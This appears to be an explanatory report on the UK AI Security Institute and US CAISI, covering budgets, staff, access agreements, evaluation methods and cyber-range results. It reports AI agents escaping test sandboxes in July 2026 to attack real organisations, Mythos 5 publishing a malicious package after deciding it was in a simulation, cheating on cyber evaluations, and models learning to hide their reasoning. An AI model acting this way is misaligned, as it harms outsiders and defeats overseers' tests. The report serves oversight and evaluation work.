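| £100 million (2023) | Start-up money for the British taskforce | Yes, but for a broader job and not as a yearly budget |
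| £66 million (2025–26) | UK AISI's official allocation | Yes |
| £60 million a year (2026–27 to 2029–30) | DSIT's plan for UK AISI | Yes for the current year; later years could change |
| £120 million (October 2026) | Addition in the British Budget | Committed, with no period given |
| $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | CAISI's appropriation | Yes |
| $10 million over two years | Loan to CAISI | Yes, though it probably has to repay it |
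| $28.0 million (fiscal 2027) | The president's request for CAISI | No |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | No, and the bill is not law |
| $100 million | Authorisation in the Great American AI Act draft | No |

### An eighth or a sixth?

The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both are right, because each country has two reasonable budget figures.

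Hürriyet Daily News converts the £120 million addition to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $88 million and £60 million is about $80 million. The table shows how many times larger the British budget is than CAISI's.

| | CAISI's appropriation alone ($10 million) | With half of the loan ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI in 2025–26 (£66 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |
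| UK AISI in 2026–27, before the top-up (£60 million) | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Transformer's figure matches £66 million against $15 million, while the Associated Press figure is closest to £60 million against $10 million. The loan accounts for most of the difference. The appropriation alone is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, because CAISI does not have to repay it.

The gap will probably widen. If the British top-up brings UK AISI to £100 million a year and CAISI stays at $10 million, the ratio of UK AISI's budget to CAISI's will rise to more than 13. If Congress gives CAISI the full $28 million instead, the ratio will fall to just under five.

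These ratios don't account for what each institute has to pay for. UK AISI's budget includes grants to outside scientists. CAISI is part of NIST and shares the $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI work with the agency's other AI researchers.

### The other bodies

Most of the figures for institutes elsewhere come from launch announcements, so they are a poor guide to what any institute spends in a year.

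| Body | Sum announced | What it pays for | Why it is not like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | The institute and research by outside scientists | An average of C$10 million a year, which may not match any single year |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | S$50 million (2022) | A university research centre | Dates from two years before the centre became the national institute, and covers other subjects such as privacy technology |
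| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (2025) | Setting up the institute | A total for a new body, not a year's spending |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (2024) | Setting up the office | The office also enforces the EU's AI Act, and the money came from existing EU programmes |
| IndiaAI Mission, "Safe and Trusted AI" programme | ₹204.6 million (2024) | Research projects and tools | Dates from before India announced its institute |

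Canada's average of C$10 million is worth less than CAISI's US$10 million. The EU's AI Office has to enforce laws as well as study models, so the European sum is less generous than it looks. Japan's and South Korea's institutes are part of larger state bodies, so a budget for either institute alone would leave out whatever its host provides.

### How small is small?

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. At that rate, CAISI's yearly appropriation would have lasted the company about twelve and a half hours, and UK AISI's £66 million less than five days.

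Comparisons like this show that governments or companies could easily find money for testing if they wanted to. They do not show that the institutes have too little, because testing a product usually costs far less than developing it. But they do give a reason to worry about flat budgets. If a thorough test of each new model needs more computing time than a test of the last one, as seems likely for agents that work for hours, $10 million buys fewer tests every year.

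The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2024, some 94 times CAISI's and nearly 11 times UK AISI's. But it licenses and inspects more than 90 power reactors and can order an unsafe one to shut down, while the two AI institutes license nothing. Its budget gives some idea of what the United States will pay for a full system of permits and inspections, but a voluntary testing laboratory could do its job well on much less.

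A better way to judge an institute's budget would be to multiply the cost of one thorough evaluation by the number of models that need one. This calculation would at least have given Obernolte's committee a basis for choosing between $20 million, $28 million and $100 million.

### Money from the companies

The British package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Paul, in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, says it has up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government. The Treasury's text confirms the companies' contribution but specifies that it is "in AI model credits", which let the lab's scientists use the companies' models without paying but can't be spent on salaries or equipment.

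The £300 million figure is three times the lab's cash budget. The £200 million is also a maximum, and credits usually cost a company less to provide than their list price. The offer may be, as the Treasury says, a "vote of confidence" in British work on AI and biology, but it also gives two suppliers an early place in a new public laboratory.

The lab is separate from UK AISI and mainly watches for dangerous pathogens. A scientist who uses a donated model to look for signs of a new virus has little reason to hide that model's faults. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if the same companies paid for UK AISI, whose testers have to tell ministers when a company's product is dangerous. The Treasury mentions no company contribution to the institute's £120 million.

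There is nevertheless a good case for making developers pay for testing. Taxpayers currently pay to test products that private companies sell, and the companies benefit when government testers find a weakness before criminals do. The cost would be small for them. If OpenAI alone had paid UK AISI's entire £60 million, the charge would have equalled a little over 1% of its computing bill for 2024.

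Governments charge other industries this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from the companies it licenses. American drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992 to help cover the cost of reviewing their products.

A government could charge a fee for each evaluation or collect a levy from every developer above a certain size. Fee income rises when companies release more models, so the institute can afford to test them. Levy income is steadier and does not depend on whether a particular company wants a test that year.

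Neither would free CAISI from Congress. American agencies must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill (2026) includes such an exception for another Commerce Department agency, the International Trade Administration. It would give the agency $590 million for 2027, including $12 million in fees that the agency could keep and use. Appropriators could write a similar clause for CAISI, but they could also leave it out the next year.

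The main objection to charging developers a fee is that testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. The danger is greater under a voluntary system than in nuclear power, because an AI developer that disliked its results could withhold both its next model and its money. The institute's managers would know this whenever they discussed a draft report with the company. A fee would also make companies less willing to take part, and only those that did would pay it.

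Compulsory payment removes that threat, but not all of the payer's influence. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it can't walk away. But the agency negotiates its targets for review times with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees, and critics have long complained that this makes speed too important.

A levy would protect the testers better if Parliament or Congress fixed the rate in law, the tax authorities collected it, and the institute received the same amount whatever it found. Chinese developers of open-weight models might still pay nothing, so taxpayers or the other developers would have to pay for testing those models.

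Donated credits are harder to protect because the company that gives them also controls the service they pay for. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped contributing to the biosecurity lab, ministers would have to find the money to buy access to that company's models, or the lab's scientists would have to switch to other models.

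## Staff, computing power and access to models

An institute with more money can hire testers and rent computers, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to share it. Money also has a limited effect on staffing and computing power, because experienced testers are scarce and much of the computing takes place on the developers' own machines.

### Finding people who can run the tests

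In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. Adam Beaumont, then its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's chief scientist and its research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so the American centre probably employs a few dozen people. Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. At OpenAI, Christiano led work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend.

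Every departure matters in a team that small. CAISI lost two directors between April and July. The White House removed Collin Burns, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor's resignation left the centre without a permanent head. The Associated Press mentions other departures but gives no number. Reuters reported that the White House planned to take three more senior officials, which would leave CAISI with fewer experienced people to supervise its tests.

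CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing expertise. It leads a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings in specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, 2026). CAISI can therefore ask a government biologist whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, rather than hiring its own. But the borrowed specialists have other jobs, and their agencies decide how much time they can spare.

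Pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, while the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, often with shares as well. The 15 experts whom H.R. 9363 would exempt from the usual hiring rules could make up a large part of a centre of this size.

Government testers can work on unreleased models from competing companies. A researcher at UK AISI may examine both OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whereas a researcher at OpenAI doesn't normally get to examine Anthropic's.

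Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported, in which they would work in government for a limited period and then return to other jobs. More people would probably accept a civil servant's salary for two years than for twenty, and they would bring recent knowledge of how companies build models. But they would leave just as they were becoming most useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that outside teams find more complex weaknesses when they work on a system over a long period than in a single evaluation. If the testers changed every two years, their successors would have to relearn much of what they knew about the systems.

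UK AISI loses people too. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, left her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser but did not say whether the adviser would also work at the institute. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk at UK AISI, now runs research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

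### When the testers come from the companies

Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, and Collin Burns, who ran CAISI for four days, came from Anthropic. Such appointments risk bias, because a tester may own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to return. Without falsifying anything, a biased tester could stop looking for weaknesses a few days early or describe a serious one in mild terms. Tours of duty increase the risk, because a tester on a two-year contract has to think about the next job from the start.

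Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a separate public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts are too serious for a person to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. Both questions matter at least as much for a tester who has seen the unreleased models of several rival companies.

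Defenders of these appointments reply that few other people have the skills. Someone who has never worked on a large model may struggle to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly built test. University researchers could fill some posts, but most have had little access to unreleased frontier models. This is a good reason to hire from industry, but the conflicts of interest still matter, and the usual remedies are hard on a small institute. If Christiano had to stand aside whenever OpenAI submitted a model, CAISI would carry out some of its most important evaluations without its head of AI safety. A long ban on joining a company after leaving government would deter the people Kratsios wants for tours of duty.

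Requiring testers to sell their shares looks like the best rule to start with. It removes their most direct financial interest and still lets them work on every model, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

### Computing power

When only the developer holds a model, an institute tests it by sending requests to the developer's machines, which do the heavy computing needed to produce the answers. The institute's own machines run everything around the model, such as a simulated network that it has to break into. With an open-weight model, the institute can run both the model and the test environment itself.

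UK AISI has priority access to the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme (an exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations a second). Together these represent more than £1.5 billion of computing, which the institute shares with other researchers. The machines are useful for the institute's own research and for testing open-weight models. They help much less with unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have to stay on the developer's systems.

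Neither institute publishes a standard figure for the computing power that a large evaluation uses, but the number of runs gives a rough idea. In July 2026 UK AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the same month the company reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity testing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers many evaluations.

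Testers need so many attempts because a model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous. If a model can break into a network in one attempt out of 100, and each attempt is independent, testers who make ten attempts will miss the ability about 90% of the time. With 43 attempts, they will still miss it about 65% of the time. They need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker with plenty of money could make that many, so an institute that can run only ten may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

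Some tests also need computing power to generate attacks. CAISI has built an automated system that generates attacks on AI agents, keeps the most promising ones and improves them over many rounds. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST says that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts.

NIST doesn't say in its outline of CAISI's agreements who pays to run the model during a test. If the developer runs it for free, a small institute can do far more testing, but the developer could slow the work by limiting the number of requests. If the institute pays the normal price, long tests of agents could quickly use up a $10 million budget. An agreement guaranteeing a minimum amount of computing for each test would avoid both problems.

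### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

To test whether a model can help someone break into a company's network, a tester can start with the public interface, the same chat window or connection that customers use. If the model refuses, the tester learns that its safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model had the ability to help. Developers' terms of service can also restrict determined attempts to get round the safeguards. CAISI's agreements waive those terms so that its staff can try.

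With *early access*, the tester can do the same work before release. Both institutes received several early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that check a conversation and block harmful content. However, a developer may keep changing a model after the test, so the results strictly apply only to the version the institute tested.

To measure a model's ability separately from its willingness, testers need a version with reduced safeguards. UK AISI can switch off some developers' cybersecurity filters because it is a trusted testing partner. The model may still refuse because it was trained to decline harmful requests, so developers sometimes provide a "helpful-only" version without that training. If a helpful-only model fails to break into a network after many attempts, the tester has much better grounds for thinking that it can't.

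Anthropic gave the two institutes a range of versions of the model, from unprotected to fully protected, so their staff could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The company also let them see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which showed how close a blocked attack had come to succeeding. It gave them internal documents too, including the list of requests that the model should refuse.

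*Visible reasoning* is the text a model writes to itself as it works through a task. It can help testers judge why a model did something. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Its actions alone would look like a deliberate attack on strangers. But in its visible reasoning, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. A developer would try to fix that faulty reasoning differently from malice.

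However, the reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had accidentally used the reasoning text in some training runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. UK AISI also examined what its agents did in the July exercise and still couldn't say for certain when they understood that their actions were real.

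A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model, retrain it or study its internal workings. A tester with the weights could check whether a little retraining removes the safeguards, or look for signs inside the model that it recognises a test. Institutes can do all this with open-weight models. Developers guard the weights of their other models because a thief could use the model without restrictions. After the July incidents, Anthropic was studying its models' internal states directly. It was discussing a narrower form of access for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, under which METR would see all the transcripts and could put new prompts to the models.

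*Classified settings* let officials check a model's answers about weapons against secret knowledge, though they don't reveal any more of the model itself. The officials' conclusions about those answers may be the most reliable available, but the public has to take them on trust. In March 2026 CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could eventually let a government test a company's model without the company seeing the government's secret questions.

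### What the agreements contain

CAISI made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept them but renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, and in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five, so SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) was wrong to conclude that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

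The Commerce Department later removed the May announcement from its website, but copies survive. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

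The public descriptions are much vaguer about what each side has to do. In its March outline, NIST says that CAISI and the developers share results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards and testers can improve their methods. It does not specify a notice period before a release, a minimum testing time or a procedure for leaving. UK AISI is no more specific about its own partnerships. It has early access to leading models and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, and it has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

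A separate American framework, set out in the executive order of June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The law firm Pillsbury says that this access comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and that the order calls for protections against insider leaks and the loss of intellectual property. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that handed over its model two days before release would be within the limit. A guaranteed minimum would be more useful for a test that needs hundreds of long attempts.

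The White House finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to most of the models it cares about, whatever the companies want.

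### Anthropic's pause in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to review its past cybersecurity tests. The same day, it found signs that its model, Claude, might have reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The tests had run in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the internet connection open.

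The company restarted its internal tests after a brief pause. External cyber evaluations of pre-release models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reported, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that they had resumed. It now requires organisations that test these models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the testers check this before every evaluation.
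- The testers first have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions the model may use.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

Stopping was prudent because the tests had already harmed outsiders, and Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection. UK AISI reached similar conclusions about its own work. On 28 July its security team discovered that agents in an exercise that month, mostly running on Mythos 5, had used the internet access the institute deliberately gave them to target real people and organisations. The institute stopped all related evaluations and later decided to limit internet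 access, monitor tests as they run and check that its tasks have solutions.

The dates also show a weakness in the arrangement. The agents in UK AISI's exercise misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. Anthropic's pause may not have covered that exercise, since it applied to external tests of pre-release models and the company had probably already given some partners access to Mythos 5. Neither organisation mentions Anthropic warning the institute during those days. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. If an agreement had required each side to report serious testing incidents to the other immediately, UK AISI might have closed its internet connection sooner.

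Anthropic also decided alone how long the pause would last and what outside testers had to do to regain access. For part of that time, only Anthropic could test its unreleased models for hacking ability. Its own checks were not a full substitute for outside testing, because it later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

The new conditions are sensible, and Anthropic says it follows them too, but one gives it a say in how others examine its models. If an outside tester wants internet access, perhaps because a human attacker would have it, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether the tester can reliably catch and stop a run that goes wrong. UK AISI would probably agree with most of those decisions for now. If it disagreed, it could run a less realistic test or none at all, and the published terms wouldn't require Anthropic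 to delay the model's release.

The parties could fix much of this without a new law. They could agree in advance on the grounds for a pause and its maximum length, and the developer could promise not to release an affected model until outside testers had received their full testing time. Keeping that promise would put a company at a disadvantage if a rival was about to launch, and under a voluntary agreement it could still withdraw.

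## How an evaluation is run, from the question to the report

An evaluation starts with a harm that officials fear and ends with a report on what one version of a model did in a set of tests. In between, testers design tasks based on that harm, measure how well people do on them, give the model tools, run it many times and check the results. A mistake at any stage can make a dangerous model look harmless or a harmless one look dangerous.

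### Turning a harm into tasks

The worry that criminals will use AI to break into companies is too vague to test. Testers need specialists to list what an attacker has to do, and then tasks that show whether a model can do it. Many of UK AISI's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag" that software can check. UK AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert.

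The tasks that are easiest to score often test only part of what causing harm would require. Finding one weakness doesn't show that a model could take over a company's network, nor does answering questions about viruses show that it could grow one. If the tasks are public, the model may also have seen the answers in its training data.

Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of test, and software can mark thousands of answers quickly. US AISI, since renamed CAISI, used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biology, to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, provided the testers asked the questions properly, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model could guide someone through laboratory work.

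Long agent tasks test an ability more directly, because the model has to do the work with software tools. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of around $10 per long attempt and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Skilled people also have to build the tasks and replace them when they become too easy for newer models, which probably costs far more than running them.

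Most of the cost of expert red-teaming of safeguards is the specialists' time. Breaking the safeguards proves that a weakness exists, but failing to break them shows only that this team couldn't do it in the weeks it had. UK AISI has automated part of the work with a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates attacks that work on many different requests.

Trials with human participants test whether people can do more harm with a model than without it, which is usually what ministers care about. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use, say, an ordinary search engine. UK AISI has used experiments with people to study how AI models persuade, and published the results in *Science*. In a weapons trial, participants would have to work on a harmless substitute, and researchers would then have to argue that it resembles the real thing.

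These trials are slow and need many people. Suppose 10% of participants succeed without the model and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20%. They would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The company may be selling a newer model by the time they have recruited all 400.

### Finding out how well people do

A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, so UK AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Their low scores show that the questions are hard, but they also make the baseline easier to beat than "PhD level" suggests.

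For cyber tasks, the usual baseline is the time an expert needs. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed people on a little over a third of its narrower tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and the institute has few timings for those, so the human baselines are weakest for the long tasks. Hiring several experts to spend a full day on each would help, but experts with ten years' experience are expensive and scarce. Anthropic's Mythos Preview already solves all six on every attempt, so the institute also needs longer tasks, which would cost more to time.

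### Getting the most out of a model

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to get the best performance a model is capable of. In the 2024 test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every part of LAB-Bench that the Americans tried except one on reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it only without tools would have understated its ability.

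An agent test works as a loop. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the model's actions so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer meant to be sealed off from the outside world, and adds the output to the record. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches its usage limit.

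Before the full test in 2024, staff ran trial versions on a smaller "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand and fixed any prompts or environments that were limiting the model's performance. They still found a few bugs in the final tasks when they reviewed the full results.

The budget is easy to get wrong. Testers usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger budgets than usual on several public tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, an even larger increase added less than half a point. Testers can't know in advance how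 much a bigger budget will help, so they have to plot the score against the budget to see whether the score has stopped rising.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete with 80% reliability hacking tasks that would take an expert roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens per task, the figure rose to 14 hours.

UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap when it tracks progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a figure. METR (2026) also cites separating scores as a reason to fix a budget, but warns that such scores become less useful when performance is still rising. The capped figure is a reasonable way to compare models, but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

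Testers can also help a model too much. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the attempts told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic in a cyber test, because a hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. It is less realistic in a chemical weapons test, since someone following a model's advice may not find out that a step was wrong until much later, if at all.

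### Inspect, the shared software

Every institute that tests agents needs software to run the loop, store the tasks and score the results. UK AISI wrote its own, called Inspect, and released it free in May 2024. A user supplies the tasks and chooses the model, its tools and a scoring method. Other programmers can add new elicitation and scoring techniques as extensions, according to AISI's documentation page, *Inspect*.

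UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* reports that Ian Hogarth hoped at the launch that Inspect would be "a building block" for safety institutes, research organisations and universities. A small institute can use it to start testing without hiring a team of engineers. A researcher who doubts a published result can rerun the test if the tasks are public. UK AISI later added a library of ready-made evaluations, and in June 2026 it released a playbook of the methods its engineers had developed.

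Inspect is still in active use. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) came out on 26 September, and its licence lets anyone use and change the code. But two institutes' scores aren't comparable just because both use Inspect, since each can still choose its own prompts, budget and tools. UK AISI also keeps some of its tasks private, so outsiders can read the code but can't see every task.

### Running, scoring and reading the results

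A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. To summarise the results, the 2024 report often uses *Pass@N*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The 97% figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily keep trying, and the 30% figure if a single failure would give the attacker away.

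Repeating trials is wasteful once the answer is clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an extension for Inspect that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned trials in an evaluation of 200 questions with ten repetitions each. The method requires more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, because a rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

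Software can reliably mark a flag or a multiple-choice answer. A second AI model often marks longer written answers, which is cheap but adds another source of error. Testers must also choose which answer counts. In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues marked only a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, and scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a real user might have followed the worse answer.

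A pass rate can also hide why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of agents at work and found refusals and faulty tool use among the failures. Neither shows that the model lacked the ability being tested.

Testers need to scrutinise successes just as closely. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag by an unintended route may still be good at hacking, but it hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Long runs produce far more text than anyone can read, and in October UK AISI released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

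### Reporting

The developer usually learns the results first. In 2024 both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model. Officials may receive more than the public does. UK AISI left its biology findings out of the joint report, and the National Cyber Security Centre turns some of the institute's cyber results into advice for businesses.

The 2024 report warns against the common mistake of reading a report as a clearance certificate, and says that users would probably discover better techniques than the testers had found in their limited time. A clean result therefore has to come with the version tested, the budget and the length of the test, so that readers can tell how hard the testers looked.

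### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, or practice network, that it built for models to attack. It simulates a company's network. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to explore, move between machines and take over the whole network without human help. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

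The range tests whether a model can combine dozens of actions, remember what worked and recover from mistakes, as a real intruder must. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time. Counting the steps a model completes also lets testers measure its progress when it doesn't finish.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and no model the institute tested could finish with less than 30 million. In May, the institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

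UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. It did not claim more because the simulated network used in the test, "The Last Ones", has no security staff watching for intruders, lacks many of the usual defensive tools, and doesn't penalise a model for doing things that would set off an alarm. A model can therefore complete the simulation despite behaviour that might quickly get it locked out of a well-run company's network.

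Adding defenders would make the test much more realistic and much harder to run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with defenders because models may soon master undefended ranges, but predicts that such tests would be significantly more complex and expensive. The testers would have to decide how skilled the defenders should be, and human defenders would behave differently from one attempt to the next. UK AISI is now working on ranges with active monitoring and responses to attacks.

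The range may also understate what a model can do. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's curve had levelled off by that point, by which they mean that ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point at the current rate. A bigger token budget might therefore have helped the older version more than the newer one.

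### What ten attempts can show

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May. Ten attempts a month are too few to show that its true success rate doubled, because a model with a constant rate of 45% could easily produce both results.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples like these. It contains every true success rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with the observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts, meaning that

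$$|\hat{p}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The number 1.96 gives an interval that should contain the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The table shows how the intervals would shrink if the testers made more attempts and saw the same success rates.

| Attempts with each version | 95% interval if 30% succeed | 95% interval if 60% succeed |
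|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 60% | 31 to 83% |
| 40 | 18 to 45% | 45 to 74% |
| 100 | 22 to 40% | 50 to 69% |

The two versions should be compared directly, because overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equally good. Together they had nine successes. If both had the same true success rate, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of improvement. A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also finished UK AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before.

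Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts. The main obstacle may be time rather than the cost of computing. Going by the earlier figures for 50 million tokens, an attempt with 100 million would cost about $20 on average and about $120 at most, if cost rises in line with tokens. Ninety more attempts would then cost between $1,800 and $10,800 per version, though an expensive new model could cost several times that. Even CAISI could afford this for one test. But an institute has many tests to run on each model, often in a short period before release, and staff have to check the transcripts of every extra run.

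More attempts also wouldn't show whether the model could break into a different network. The error bars in the 2024 report mainly reflect the choice of tasks, because the institutes averaged over many of them. "The Last Ones" is a single task, so its Wilson interval covers only chance variation between attempts at it. After about 40 attempts, the testers would probably learn more from a third range than from another 60 attempts at the first.

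The April result was already enough for a minister deciding whether to warn companies. Even at the bottom of the interval, a model that succeeds 11% of the time has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The minister would need greater precision to judge whether the danger had grown since the last version, or which of two companies' models was more capable. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview, for example, each finished in 3 of 10 attempts, so the results did not show which was more capable.

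### From the first joint tests to Mythos
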